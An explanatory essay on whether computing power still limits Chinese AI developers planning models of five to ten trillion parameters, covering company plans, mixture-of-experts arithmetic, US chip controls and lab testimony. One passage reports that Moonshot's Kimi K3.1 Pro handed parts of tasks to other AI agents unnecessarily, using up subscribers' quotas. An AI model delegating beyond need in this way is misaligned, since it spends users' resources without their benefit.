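# Is compute still the bottleneck for Chinese AI models of five to ten trillion parameters?

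## The planned models and what a compute bottleneck means

Developers usually measure a large language model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Chinese companies passed one trillion only recently. Alibaba was among the first, in September 2025, and DeepSeek followed in late April 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. By the autumn of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek had each stated plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters or been reported to have them. All three work under American export controls, which since 2022 have restricted the sale of the fastest AI chips to China. The plans raise the question of whether a shortage of computing power, or "compute", still limits what Chinese developers can build.

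### The three plans

Alibaba's plan has the best evidence behind it, because the chief executive announced it himself. On September 22, the day of the company's yearly cloud conference, Eddie Wu said that Alibaba would train a model with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jakarta Post, *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). The press release, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), said that Qwen 4, the next in Alibaba's Qwen family of models, was then in training. The company "projected" the larger size only for the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5. Qwen4-Max, the top version of Qwen 4, came out on November 16 with 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, according to Singh (2026), *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*.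 Three days later Alibaba told investors that it was training its next-generation Qwen on chips of its own design, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That model may or may not be the first of the larger ones.

The reports about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, all rely on anonymous sources, and they conflict. On August 7 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model of as many as 10 trillion parameters, which is close to outside estimates of the size of Anthropic's largest model. Reuters, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, said it could not immediately verify the report and that ByteDance did not immediately respond. A day earlier, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (Chen and Gao, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported that ByteDance was discussing a model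 of more than 5 trillion parameters, but that the plan was at an early stage and might never lead to a release. A person close to Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, compared the plan to a gamble.

The two reported sizes are compatible, since ten trillion is more than five trillion. The two reported stages are harder to reconcile, unless the Financial Times's sources were counting early test runs as pre-training. Later events fit LatePost's account a little better. Chen and Gao wrote that Seed was reorganising its teams and allocating resources for the new model, and two weeks later TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) described a reorganisation that Seed had reportedly just completed. If Seed was still assigning roles in mid-August, it was probably not far into a ten-trillion-parameter run at the start of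 the month, though a large company can do both at once.

DeepSeek's plan is the most distant. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company was training a model of 2 trillion parameters and meant to build one of 8 trillion later. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* and *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, both attribute these figures to The Information, a US technology outlet. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people for what Liang told the investors about chips. DeepSeek was also close to completing a funding round worth about 7.5 billion dollars, so Liang had reason to name large numbers. The 2-trillion model is probably real and near, but the larger one is still only an intention.

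As of early December 2026, no Chinese company appears to have released a model of 5 trillion parameters or more. This is only weak evidence against the plans, because pre-training takes three to six months, according to the Financial Times. A ByteDance run that began in early August would therefore end between early November and early February, with more work to do before release. UDN's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手* relays a November Bloomberg report that Seed's last major language model came out in June. Market guesses were that DeepSeek would release its 2-trillion-parameter model, under the name V4.1-Pro, in the second half of October, but its October 17 release was a minor update to a much smaller model, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

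### Parameters, tokens and experts

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A straight line drawn through points on a graph has two, its slope and its height, and fitting the line means adjusting both until it passes close to the points. Training a language model with trillions of parameters works the same way, except that the model is fitted to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, so "bottleneck" might become "bottle" and "neck". DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, its largest model so far, on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

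V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, for any one token. It has a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which a small routing component sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks ("experts"). The chips must hold all of an MoE model's parameters in memory, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, the ones used for that token.

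The table gives both for the largest Chinese models already released.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | about 95 billion | 3.9% |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |
| Ernie 5.0 | Baidu | over 2 trillion | not given | |
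| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | not given | |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Two of the rows need caution. TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported the total for Qwen3.8-Max from its August launch, but the active figure is calculated from Alibaba's statement that Qwen4-Max activates 71 billion parameters, 25 per cent fewer than Qwen3.8-Max. The Ernie 5.0 row relies on a user's post, ifeng's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), and is hard to reconcile with the Reuters statement that LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro were China's largest models until K3 appeared in July. Moonshot also has a newer model, Kimi K3.1, which Alibaba compared with Qwen4-Max; Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* mentions it without giving its size.

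The figures for the planned models are total parameter counts, but the arithmetic per token depends mainly on how many parameters are active. If DeepSeek's 8-trillion model had the same active share as V4-Pro, it would use about 245 billion parameters per token and need five times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. If DeepSeek instead kept the active count at 49 billion and only added experts, the arithmetic per token would barely change, though the model would still need five times the memory. The real design will probably fall between the two. The active share has been falling, from 5.5 per cent in DeepSeek's V3 (37 billion of 671 billion parameters) in late 2024 to about 3 per cent in V4-Pro, and Alibaba has just cut its active count by a quarter without changing the total. The active count can also differ between input and output. In September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash,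 with 552 billion parameters in total, of which 8 billion are active when the model processes input and 16 billion when it produces output.

### From training to chips

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, writes working code and carries out long tasks. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, in areas including mathematics and code, and then trained a single model on their outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The term often refers to copying a competitor's model, but here DeepSeek trained both the specialists and the final model.

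Post-training can affect a model's quality without changing its parameter count. In a press release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, Alibaba claims that a month of automated work on Qwen3.8-Max, including new post-training, raised the model's score from 40 to 45 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

Engineers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. For V4-Pro, that is about 294 billion FLOP per token, or roughly 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) over the 33 trillion tokens of pre-training.

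Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI training in 2023, and its peak speed is just under a thousand trillion FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, peaks at about 148 trillion, so nearly seven H20s make one H100-equivalent. The conversion is based only on peak speed. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect utilization, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. At 40 per cent utilization, an H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

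A number of chips also does not measure total compute unless it comes with a length of time. The Standard repeats a calculation from the mainland Chinese press that DeepSeek's 2-trillion-parameter model would need 30,000 H100s or H200s, or 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The calculation does not include a number of days, and 30,000 chips running for one month do as much computation as 10,000 running for three. The figures also match those in the ifeng post, whose writer had asked an AI system to guess the model's design, so they are not evidence of what DeepSeek needs.

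### The American controls, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China any chip that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, which covered the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. A year later the department dropped the test for links and set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack their speed into a small area. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 and the H800 both score about 15,800, so the new rule covered the H800 too, while the H20, at about 2,400, stayed under the limit. Other rules restrict China's own chips. Foreign factories, above all TSMC in Taiwan, need a licence to make advanced AI processors for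 Chinese designers, and in December 2024 the department added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor that keeps it supplied with data. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, but it relented in July, and in December President Trump said that he would allow sales of the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. These rules mostly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chip in a data centre abroad and use it over the network. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this practice, known as remote access.

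### When compute binds

An AI developer can run short of money or data as well as compute. Money does not look scarce here. Huxiu puts DeepSeek's outside funding at close to 15 billion dollars once the second round closes, and computing infrastructure is one of its stated uses. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that ByteDance will invest up to 70 billion dollars over three years. Data may well be scarce. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff this autumn that Seed's pre-training data sets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading American developers.

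Compute is a binding bottleneck if having more of it, with nothing else changed, would bring the model sooner or make it better. We can test this by imagining that the developer has twice the chips but the same money, data and staff. The extra chips could change three things, which need separate answers: whether the developer can complete the run at all, how long the run takes, and how good the finished model is compared with its American rivals.

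DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Suppose that another developer repeats the run, and that doubling the chips halves the time (in practice it saves slightly less, because larger groups of chips lose more time to communication). The run would take 58 days with 2,000 chips and 232 days with 500. With 100 chips it would take more than three years, which is too long to be of much practical use.

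The developer with 500 chips ends up with essentially the same model as the one with 2,000, but almost six months later. By then rivals have moved on, so its model compares less well with theirs. A company also can't use all its chips for training, because it needs some to serve users. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours in October, and that some experts blamed a lack of computing resources. If DeepSeek moves chips from training to serving users, its next training run will take longer.

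A rival with 20,000 chips could do ten times the arithmetic in the same 58 days and use it for a larger model, more text, or trial runs that show which design deserves the full effort. The developer with 2,000 chips would finish its run and still be behind. Someone who asks only whether Chinese companies finish large runs would therefore conclude that compute is no longer the bottleneck, while someone who compares the finished models could accept the same facts and conclude that it still is.

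If the developer with 2,000 chips has already used all the good text it owns, another 2,000 chips would let it finish the model in 29 days but would not make the model much better. Compute would still limit how soon the developer could finish, but the shortage of data would limit the model's quality.

ByteDance may be in something like this position. If the Financial Times is right, the company had enough chips by August to start on a model of up to ten trillion parameters. Yet Zhang told the same staff meeting that ByteDance would not match OpenAI and Anthropic before 2029 or 2030, and data was among the problems he stressed. More chips would not supply the missing text. But pre-training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so if ByteDance did assemble a data set ten times larger, one full pass through it would take ten times the compute.

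## The case that compute still holds Chinese labs back

When Eddie Wu announced in September that Alibaba planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, he also said that supply constraints were limiting how fast the company could expand its AI services, according to RTTNews' *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Plans 20-Gigawatt Data Center Expansion* (2026). People who think compute still holds Chinese labs back mostly argue that a run of this size will take longer and produce a weaker model than if the company could buy all the chips it wanted, rather than that it is impossible.

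Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese companies have money but can't freely turn it into advanced chips.
2. Each company therefore has a limited stock of chips to divide between serving users, running experiments and training its next model.
3. As more people use the models, serving them takes up more of the chips, so new models come later and researchers can try fewer ideas.
4. American developers have perhaps ten times as much compute, and clever engineering makes up only part of the difference.

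There is good evidence that money alone does not solve the chip shortage. In January 2026 several Chinese AI companies, including the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, raised more than a billion dollars by listing in Hong Kong. That money can pay engineers and rent data centres, but it can't create advanced processors or the memory they need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance*. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip this year, far fewer than customers want, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho says that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

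### Testimony from the labs

Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing on January 10, 2026, that OpenAI was devoting a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas for his side "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". He estimated that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic at less than 20 per cent.

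Lin's complaint is mainly about the quality of later models. He said Alibaba was short of compute for the long-term research that would improve them. The shortage did not stop Alibaba from completing large runs, since it released two models of 2.4 trillion parameters later that year.

Other speakers at the conference gave different reasons for China's position. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap with the United States might be widening, but his reason was that American companies had many unreleased models, which is little evidence about the role of compute. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking but also complained that its researchers lacked a "risk-taking spirit", which more chips would not necessarily fix.

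Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal in November that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, especially the rollout of new models, partly because of computing shortages. Two of the three companies are planning models of more than five trillion parameters. This is probably the best testimony on how long a model takes, since the engineers are close to the work and were describing past events. But the story in Hindustan Times doesn't name them or say which models were delayed or by how much. Since the engineers blamed the shortages only in part, there may also have been other causes, such as bad data or a failed design.

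The executives spoke a few days after the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access, on November 16. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that everyone would have less advanced compute to work with, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He also acknowledged that Tencent's next model would now take longer to train, according to Ganglani (2026), *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Tencent has not announced a model of five trillion parameters, so his forecast is relevant to the three planned models only because their developers face the same rule.

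A day after Lau spoke, Wu told Alibaba's investors that compute in the Chinese market might be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支*. Alibaba would probably train the larger Qwen models in those years. Wu said that the company might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the centres can draw. He also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the next fiscal year. It had grown by 53 per cent in the latest quarter, according to iFeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

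On the same call, however, Wu said that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Both remarks can be true, because if the supply of Chinese chips doubled while demand tripled, the shortage would still get worse.

### Reasons to discount the testimony

Executives may benefit from saying they are short of compute. A shortage lets them explain a late model without blaming their own staff. Alibaba also designs chips and rents out computing power, and a seller can charge more for something scarce. But a company that fears further American controls has a reason to play down the shortage, because admitting that the controls hurt might encourage Washington to add more.

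We can check at least one executive, Lau, against his earlier statements. In May 2025 he told investors that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train its models for "a few more generations", and that it was moving away from the American belief that better models need ever larger clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. That August he again called the supply adequate for training, according to CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate*. In November 2025 he said that Tencent had enough chips for its own use and that the shortage limited only what it could rent to cloud customers, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*.

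So Lau did not usually claim a shortage. He may have been too optimistic in 2025, since investors wanted reassurance, but he changed his account of training only after the new American rule, which makes his warning more believable. It also makes Tencent poor evidence for a shortage of training compute before the rule. Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that in the quarter that ended in September 2026, the company was still giving more of its compute to cloud customers, including those who rent its chips. If Tencent had badly needed training compute, it would presumably have kept those chips, unless they were poorly suited to training.

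Wu's warning was risky, because investors usually dislike a lower growth target. Alibaba's American shares closed 1.3 per cent down after the results, but its Hong Kong shares were up by more than 2 per cent the next morning, even as the market fell. It's hard to tell from this whether his candour hurt the share price.

### Rationing at Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot and DeepSeek have also limited what their users can do, which loses them business and is harder to dismiss than words alone. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on Friday, July 17, and had stopped accepting new subscribers by Sunday. Requests had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limits of its clusters, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI pauses Kimi subscriptions amid surging demand, IPO push*. The company spoke of "unprecedented compute challenges".

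*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot promised "all available computing resources" to existing subscribers. Moonshot probably meant the chips it had already set aside for users, since taken literally the promise would mean it had stopped training altogether. It was also trying to raise up to 2 billion dollars and preparing to list its shares, so it probably didn't mind investors hearing that it had more demand than it could serve.

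In October Moonshot again apologised for limiting use, after releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the trouble came from its software. The model was handing parts of its tasks to other AI agents unnecessarily, which used up subscribers' quotas, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*. The company changed the settings so that the model would do this less and produce shorter output. So the October limits are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than the July ones.

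A company that runs short of chips for serving a surge of users after a launch may still be able to train a large model. Moonshot had just finished the largest Chinese model so far. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports the view of Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. He wrote that K3 had cut the American lead in capability from months to weeks, but that serving it to millions of people would take billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy. In his view, chip controls mainly hurt Chinese labs' ability to reach users abroad.

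The DeepSeek case is more useful because the scarce chips there seem to have gone to training. On November 15, users of its chatbot reported that it no longer supported long conversations that had been idle for more than seven days. The notice gave insufficient computing power as the reason, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek應用及網頁端據報因算力不足* (2026). DeepSeek also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and capped daily use. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company was shifting computing resources to prioritize training. The limits appeared a day before the Commerce Department announced its rule, so they were probably not a response to it.

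World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級* reports that people in the industry have a different explanation. A chatbot's chips keep intermediate results from each conversation in memory (the "KV cache") so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. Long, idle conversations can tie up this memory, and DeepSeek could free it for active users by dropping them. DeepSeek had many active users. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V4.1-Flash handled 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of October 19 to 25, about nine times as many as in the week before.

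The two explanations are compatible. If DeepSeek can serve the same users with less memory, it needs fewer chips for serving and can use the rest for training. Its next model would be ready sooner, but the chatbot would be somewhat worse for its users.

How much serving and training compete depends on whether the same chips can do both. They apparently can at DeepSeek, if the Journal's sources are right, but the two kinds of work seem more separate at Tencent. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the American rule would not much hurt cloud revenue because the cloud business mostly runs finished models, and Tencent's more efficient models could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Yet Lau expected the same rule to slow training. A company in that position could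 have spare chips for serving users and still be short of the ones it needs to train its next model.

### Fewer experiments

American companies run short of compute too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this his company's deepest business problem, according to World Journal. The argument that compute puts Chinese labs behind therefore depends on showing that they have much less of it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the US research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

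Most of an AI lab's compute goes to experiments, the trial runs used to choose the designs, data and training methods for a long final run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from American labs' earlier work.

This is why a lab with far less compute than its rivals can still produce a final run that looks competitive. Suppose one lab has 10 units of compute for the year and its rival has 100. Each uses 30 per cent to serve users and 5 units on a final run of the same size. The smaller lab has 2 units left for experiments and the larger has 65. Their finished models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, but the larger lab had more than thirty times as much compute for testing ideas before deciding what to build. Its model will probably be better for that reason, which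 the parameter count doesn't show.

The size of experiments matters as well as their number. Some improvements give larger gains as training compute grows. Epoch's example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A researcher who can run only small tests may underrate such an idea and drop it.

The smaller lab might make up the difference with better ideas. DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute, and Epoch AI accepts that scarcity may push labs to use compute more efficiently and take more risks, though Yao's complaint about the lack of risk-taking suggests that it doesn't always. But richer labs can test more ideas and pay more for the people who have them. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

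Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced their own versions within months. But a lab that copies still has to work out what the leader did and train its own model, which might take another three months, and the leader can use that time to make further progress. The leaders can also copy, especially from Chinese labs that publish their models and methods.

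Distillation from American models is the most promising of the shortcuts. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. The essay uses Olmo 3 as a rough guide to the savings. This open model beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it saved at most a factor of six. If distillation let a Chinese lab train with a third of the compute, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold. The lab would still need compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, because a model doesn't seem to pick up broad reasoning skill from another model's outputs alone.

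Epoch calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out that a lab with a tenth of the compute could keep up. DeepSeek once came close with R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. But DeepSeek was catching up with something that OpenAI had already shown to be possible.

The tenfold figure also describes start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu, rather than the companies with the largest plans. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan, or about 7.6 billion dollars, in the September quarter alone, according to CNA. The only estimate that covers Alibaba is Lin's from January, which put the gap at ten to a hundred times for Chinese labs in general. Ho, the Maybank analyst, expects large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to do best in the competition for chips inside China because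 they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Epoch's comparison therefore probably overstates the disadvantage of Alibaba and ByteDance. It may be a better guide to DeepSeek, which has much less money than either and is already diverting chips from serving its users.

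## The case that compute no longer decides who can train at this scale

If DeepSeek did cut back its chatbot to free chips for training, it was short of compute. But people who think compute no longer decides who can train very large models would stress that DeepSeek could still find enough for the run it cared about most. Chinese companies have kept finishing bigger models through four years of American controls.

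Cunningham (2026) states this view most fully in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. He thinks the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design their models rather than whether they can build them.

Much of Cunningham's case depends on mixture-of-experts designs. LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for an average token. Cunningham calculates that using all of them for every token would have taken 33 times as much arithmetic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 similarly sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. A developer can therefore train a model with trillions of parameters with roughly as much arithmetic as a conventional model with 50 or 100 billion would need.

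A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer. Cunningham estimates that about 27,000 of Huawei's newest chips could finish the main training run for a model like K3 in 90 days, and that 81,000 could do it in 30. The main run may use a fifth or less of the project's total compute, which also covers experiments and post-training. If the share is one fifth, the whole project would occupy 50,000 of these chips for about eight months.

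ByteDance and Alibaba can probably set aside that much. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff he was combining resources from the company's cloud, office-software and chatbot businesses to gain an advantage in compute and data. DeepSeek would find it harder. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. The same project would take about two years on those chips alone, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

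### Building models around the chips

In May 2024, before DeepSeek's success, the American investor Lux Capital's essay *Forcing China’s AI researchers to strive for chip efficiency* predicted that scarcity would make Chinese engineers more efficient and eventually reduce the American lead. After R1 came out, the World Economic Forum (2025) credited export controls with "a burst of improvisation and efficiency innovation". It gave R1's training cost as $5.6 million, but that figure covers only the final training of V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek's parent company had also stockpiled Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, so DeepSeek's early work did not depend on ingenuity alone.

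LongCat, a more recent example, saves arithmetic on long inputs by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, whereas an ordinary model compares it with all of them. It also stores common sequences of tokens in a block of 135 billion parameters, so it can look up a pattern instead of working it out. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines joined by fast links, and says this raised pre-training speed by about 30 per cent.

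Some of the model's design does not look like adaptation to weak chips. Meituan said its main difficulty was a shortage of memory, yet a large block of stored patterns takes up more memory. The company had to invent a way to spread the block across the cluster. The layout of the cluster is therefore better evidence for Cunningham's argument than the design of the model.

DeepSeek seems to have considered Huawei's hardware while designing V4. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the company had designed V4 partly for inference (running the finished model) on Huawei's Ascend chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* presents this as proof that V4 was not simply an Nvidia model moved to Chinese chips afterwards. But a company can train a model on Nvidia chips and still design it to run well on Huawei's. Epoch AI (2026), which studied 1,604 Chinese AI job advertisements, guesses that Chinese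 labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models.

Adapting to new chips also takes time. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. This work may be getting easier, because AI models can now do part of it. Moonshot says that in the last stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a particular chip.

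Moonshot says on its product site, Kimi (2026), that K3's new architecture, "together with refined training and data recipes", improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. Presumably this means that K3's methods need about 40 per cent as much compute as K2's to reach the same result. The figure is Moonshot's own, and it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training and data recipes.

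K3 also took more compute than K2. K2 used 32 billion parameters per token and K3 uses 104 billion, so K3 needed more than three times as much arithmetic for each token. If Moonshot trained both on the same amount of text, the extra compute contributed slightly more to K3's improvement than the better methods did, and it contributed more still if K3 was trained on more text. So K3 is good evidence that Moonshot can do more with each chip, but it gives little reason to think Moonshot could have built the model without a larger supply of compute.

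### Time for Chinese chipmakers

Some Chinese observers see a longer-term benefit in the controls, because companies that can't buy Nvidia chips become customers for domestic ones. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, said after the November rule that it could be "an accelerator" for Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the restrictions "a huge boost" to companies' determination to switch.

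The Chinese government may share this view. It reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 and use domestic chips instead, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The government would have had less reason to discourage these purchases if it expected the shortage to do lasting damage, although it may simply have valued independence more than speed.

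But this argument is mostly about later models, since ByteDance can't train this year's model on chips that a Chinese factory will make in 2029. Zhang also expects the rule to put acute short-term pressure on training large language models, and Chen described the rule and the American crackdown on distillation together as a "total lockdown" for now.

### Exponential View's comparison

The boldest claim for Chinese efficiency comes from Hannah Petrovic, writing in Azeem Azhar's technology newsletter, Exponential View. According to AgentWiki's machine-written summary, *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, she estimated that Chinese labs had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023. Yet their models were only six to eight months behind, which would make them about as good as American models from May or June 2025. PulseAugur's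 *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, another automated summary, attributes this to a culture of "ruthless efficiency" that the export controls accidentally created.

Petrovic's estimate accounts for the chips Chinese companies need to serve users. AgentWiki does not name the labs she compared or give a figure for the share of chips used this way. If, for example, she assumed that Chinese companies used a quarter of their compute for training and they actually used half, they would have had twice as much training compute as she estimated.

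Even if her figures are right, a lab with 2023 levels of compute can use newer methods. By the end of 2025, a Chinese lab could read two and a half years of published research and study the models other companies had released. AgentWiki says the compute gap would predict models two to three years behind, but that would be true only if the lab had learned nothing in the meantime.

If half of all progress comes from more compute and half from better methods, and the methods spread quickly, a lab 30 months behind in compute would be about 15 months behind in capability. IFP, a US think tank, reached a similar estimate. American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and IFP calculates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The two compute gaps may be the same, since a lab 30 months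 behind would have about a sixteenth of the compute if American compute had tripled every year.

That leaves about six months to explain if the real gap is seven months, or four if it is nine, as the ChinaTalk article suggests after allowing for models that American labs hold back before release. Chinese efficiency may explain some of this, but IFP thinks that distillation alone accounts for about six and a half months. IFP had little evidence for that number, so the estimate doesn't rule out a Chinese efficiency advantage, but it makes the advantage look much smaller than the roughly two years that Petrovic's comparison implies.

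Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes another writer's ten-day trip to Chinese labs, including Moonshot's offices. It reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because researchers who get unusually good results from their chips could still do better with more of them.

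### The strong and moderate versions

The strong version of this view is that compute is no longer a constraint, so more chips wouldn't get a Chinese model finished sooner or make it better. The moderate version is that scarce compute makes the training run slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Few people, if any, now hold the strong version of this view. Martin Lau came close in 2025, when he said that Tencent had enough chips for several more generations of models, but he has since said that the next one will take longer to train. Petrovic comes close on quality. She says efficiency makes up for most of the missing compute, though she still puts Chinese models behind. In a piece on LongCat, China AI Dispatch argues that export controls were a bet that China couldn't train frontier models without Nvidia, and that the bet is failing. But even if Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's,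 Chinese labs still need enough of them.

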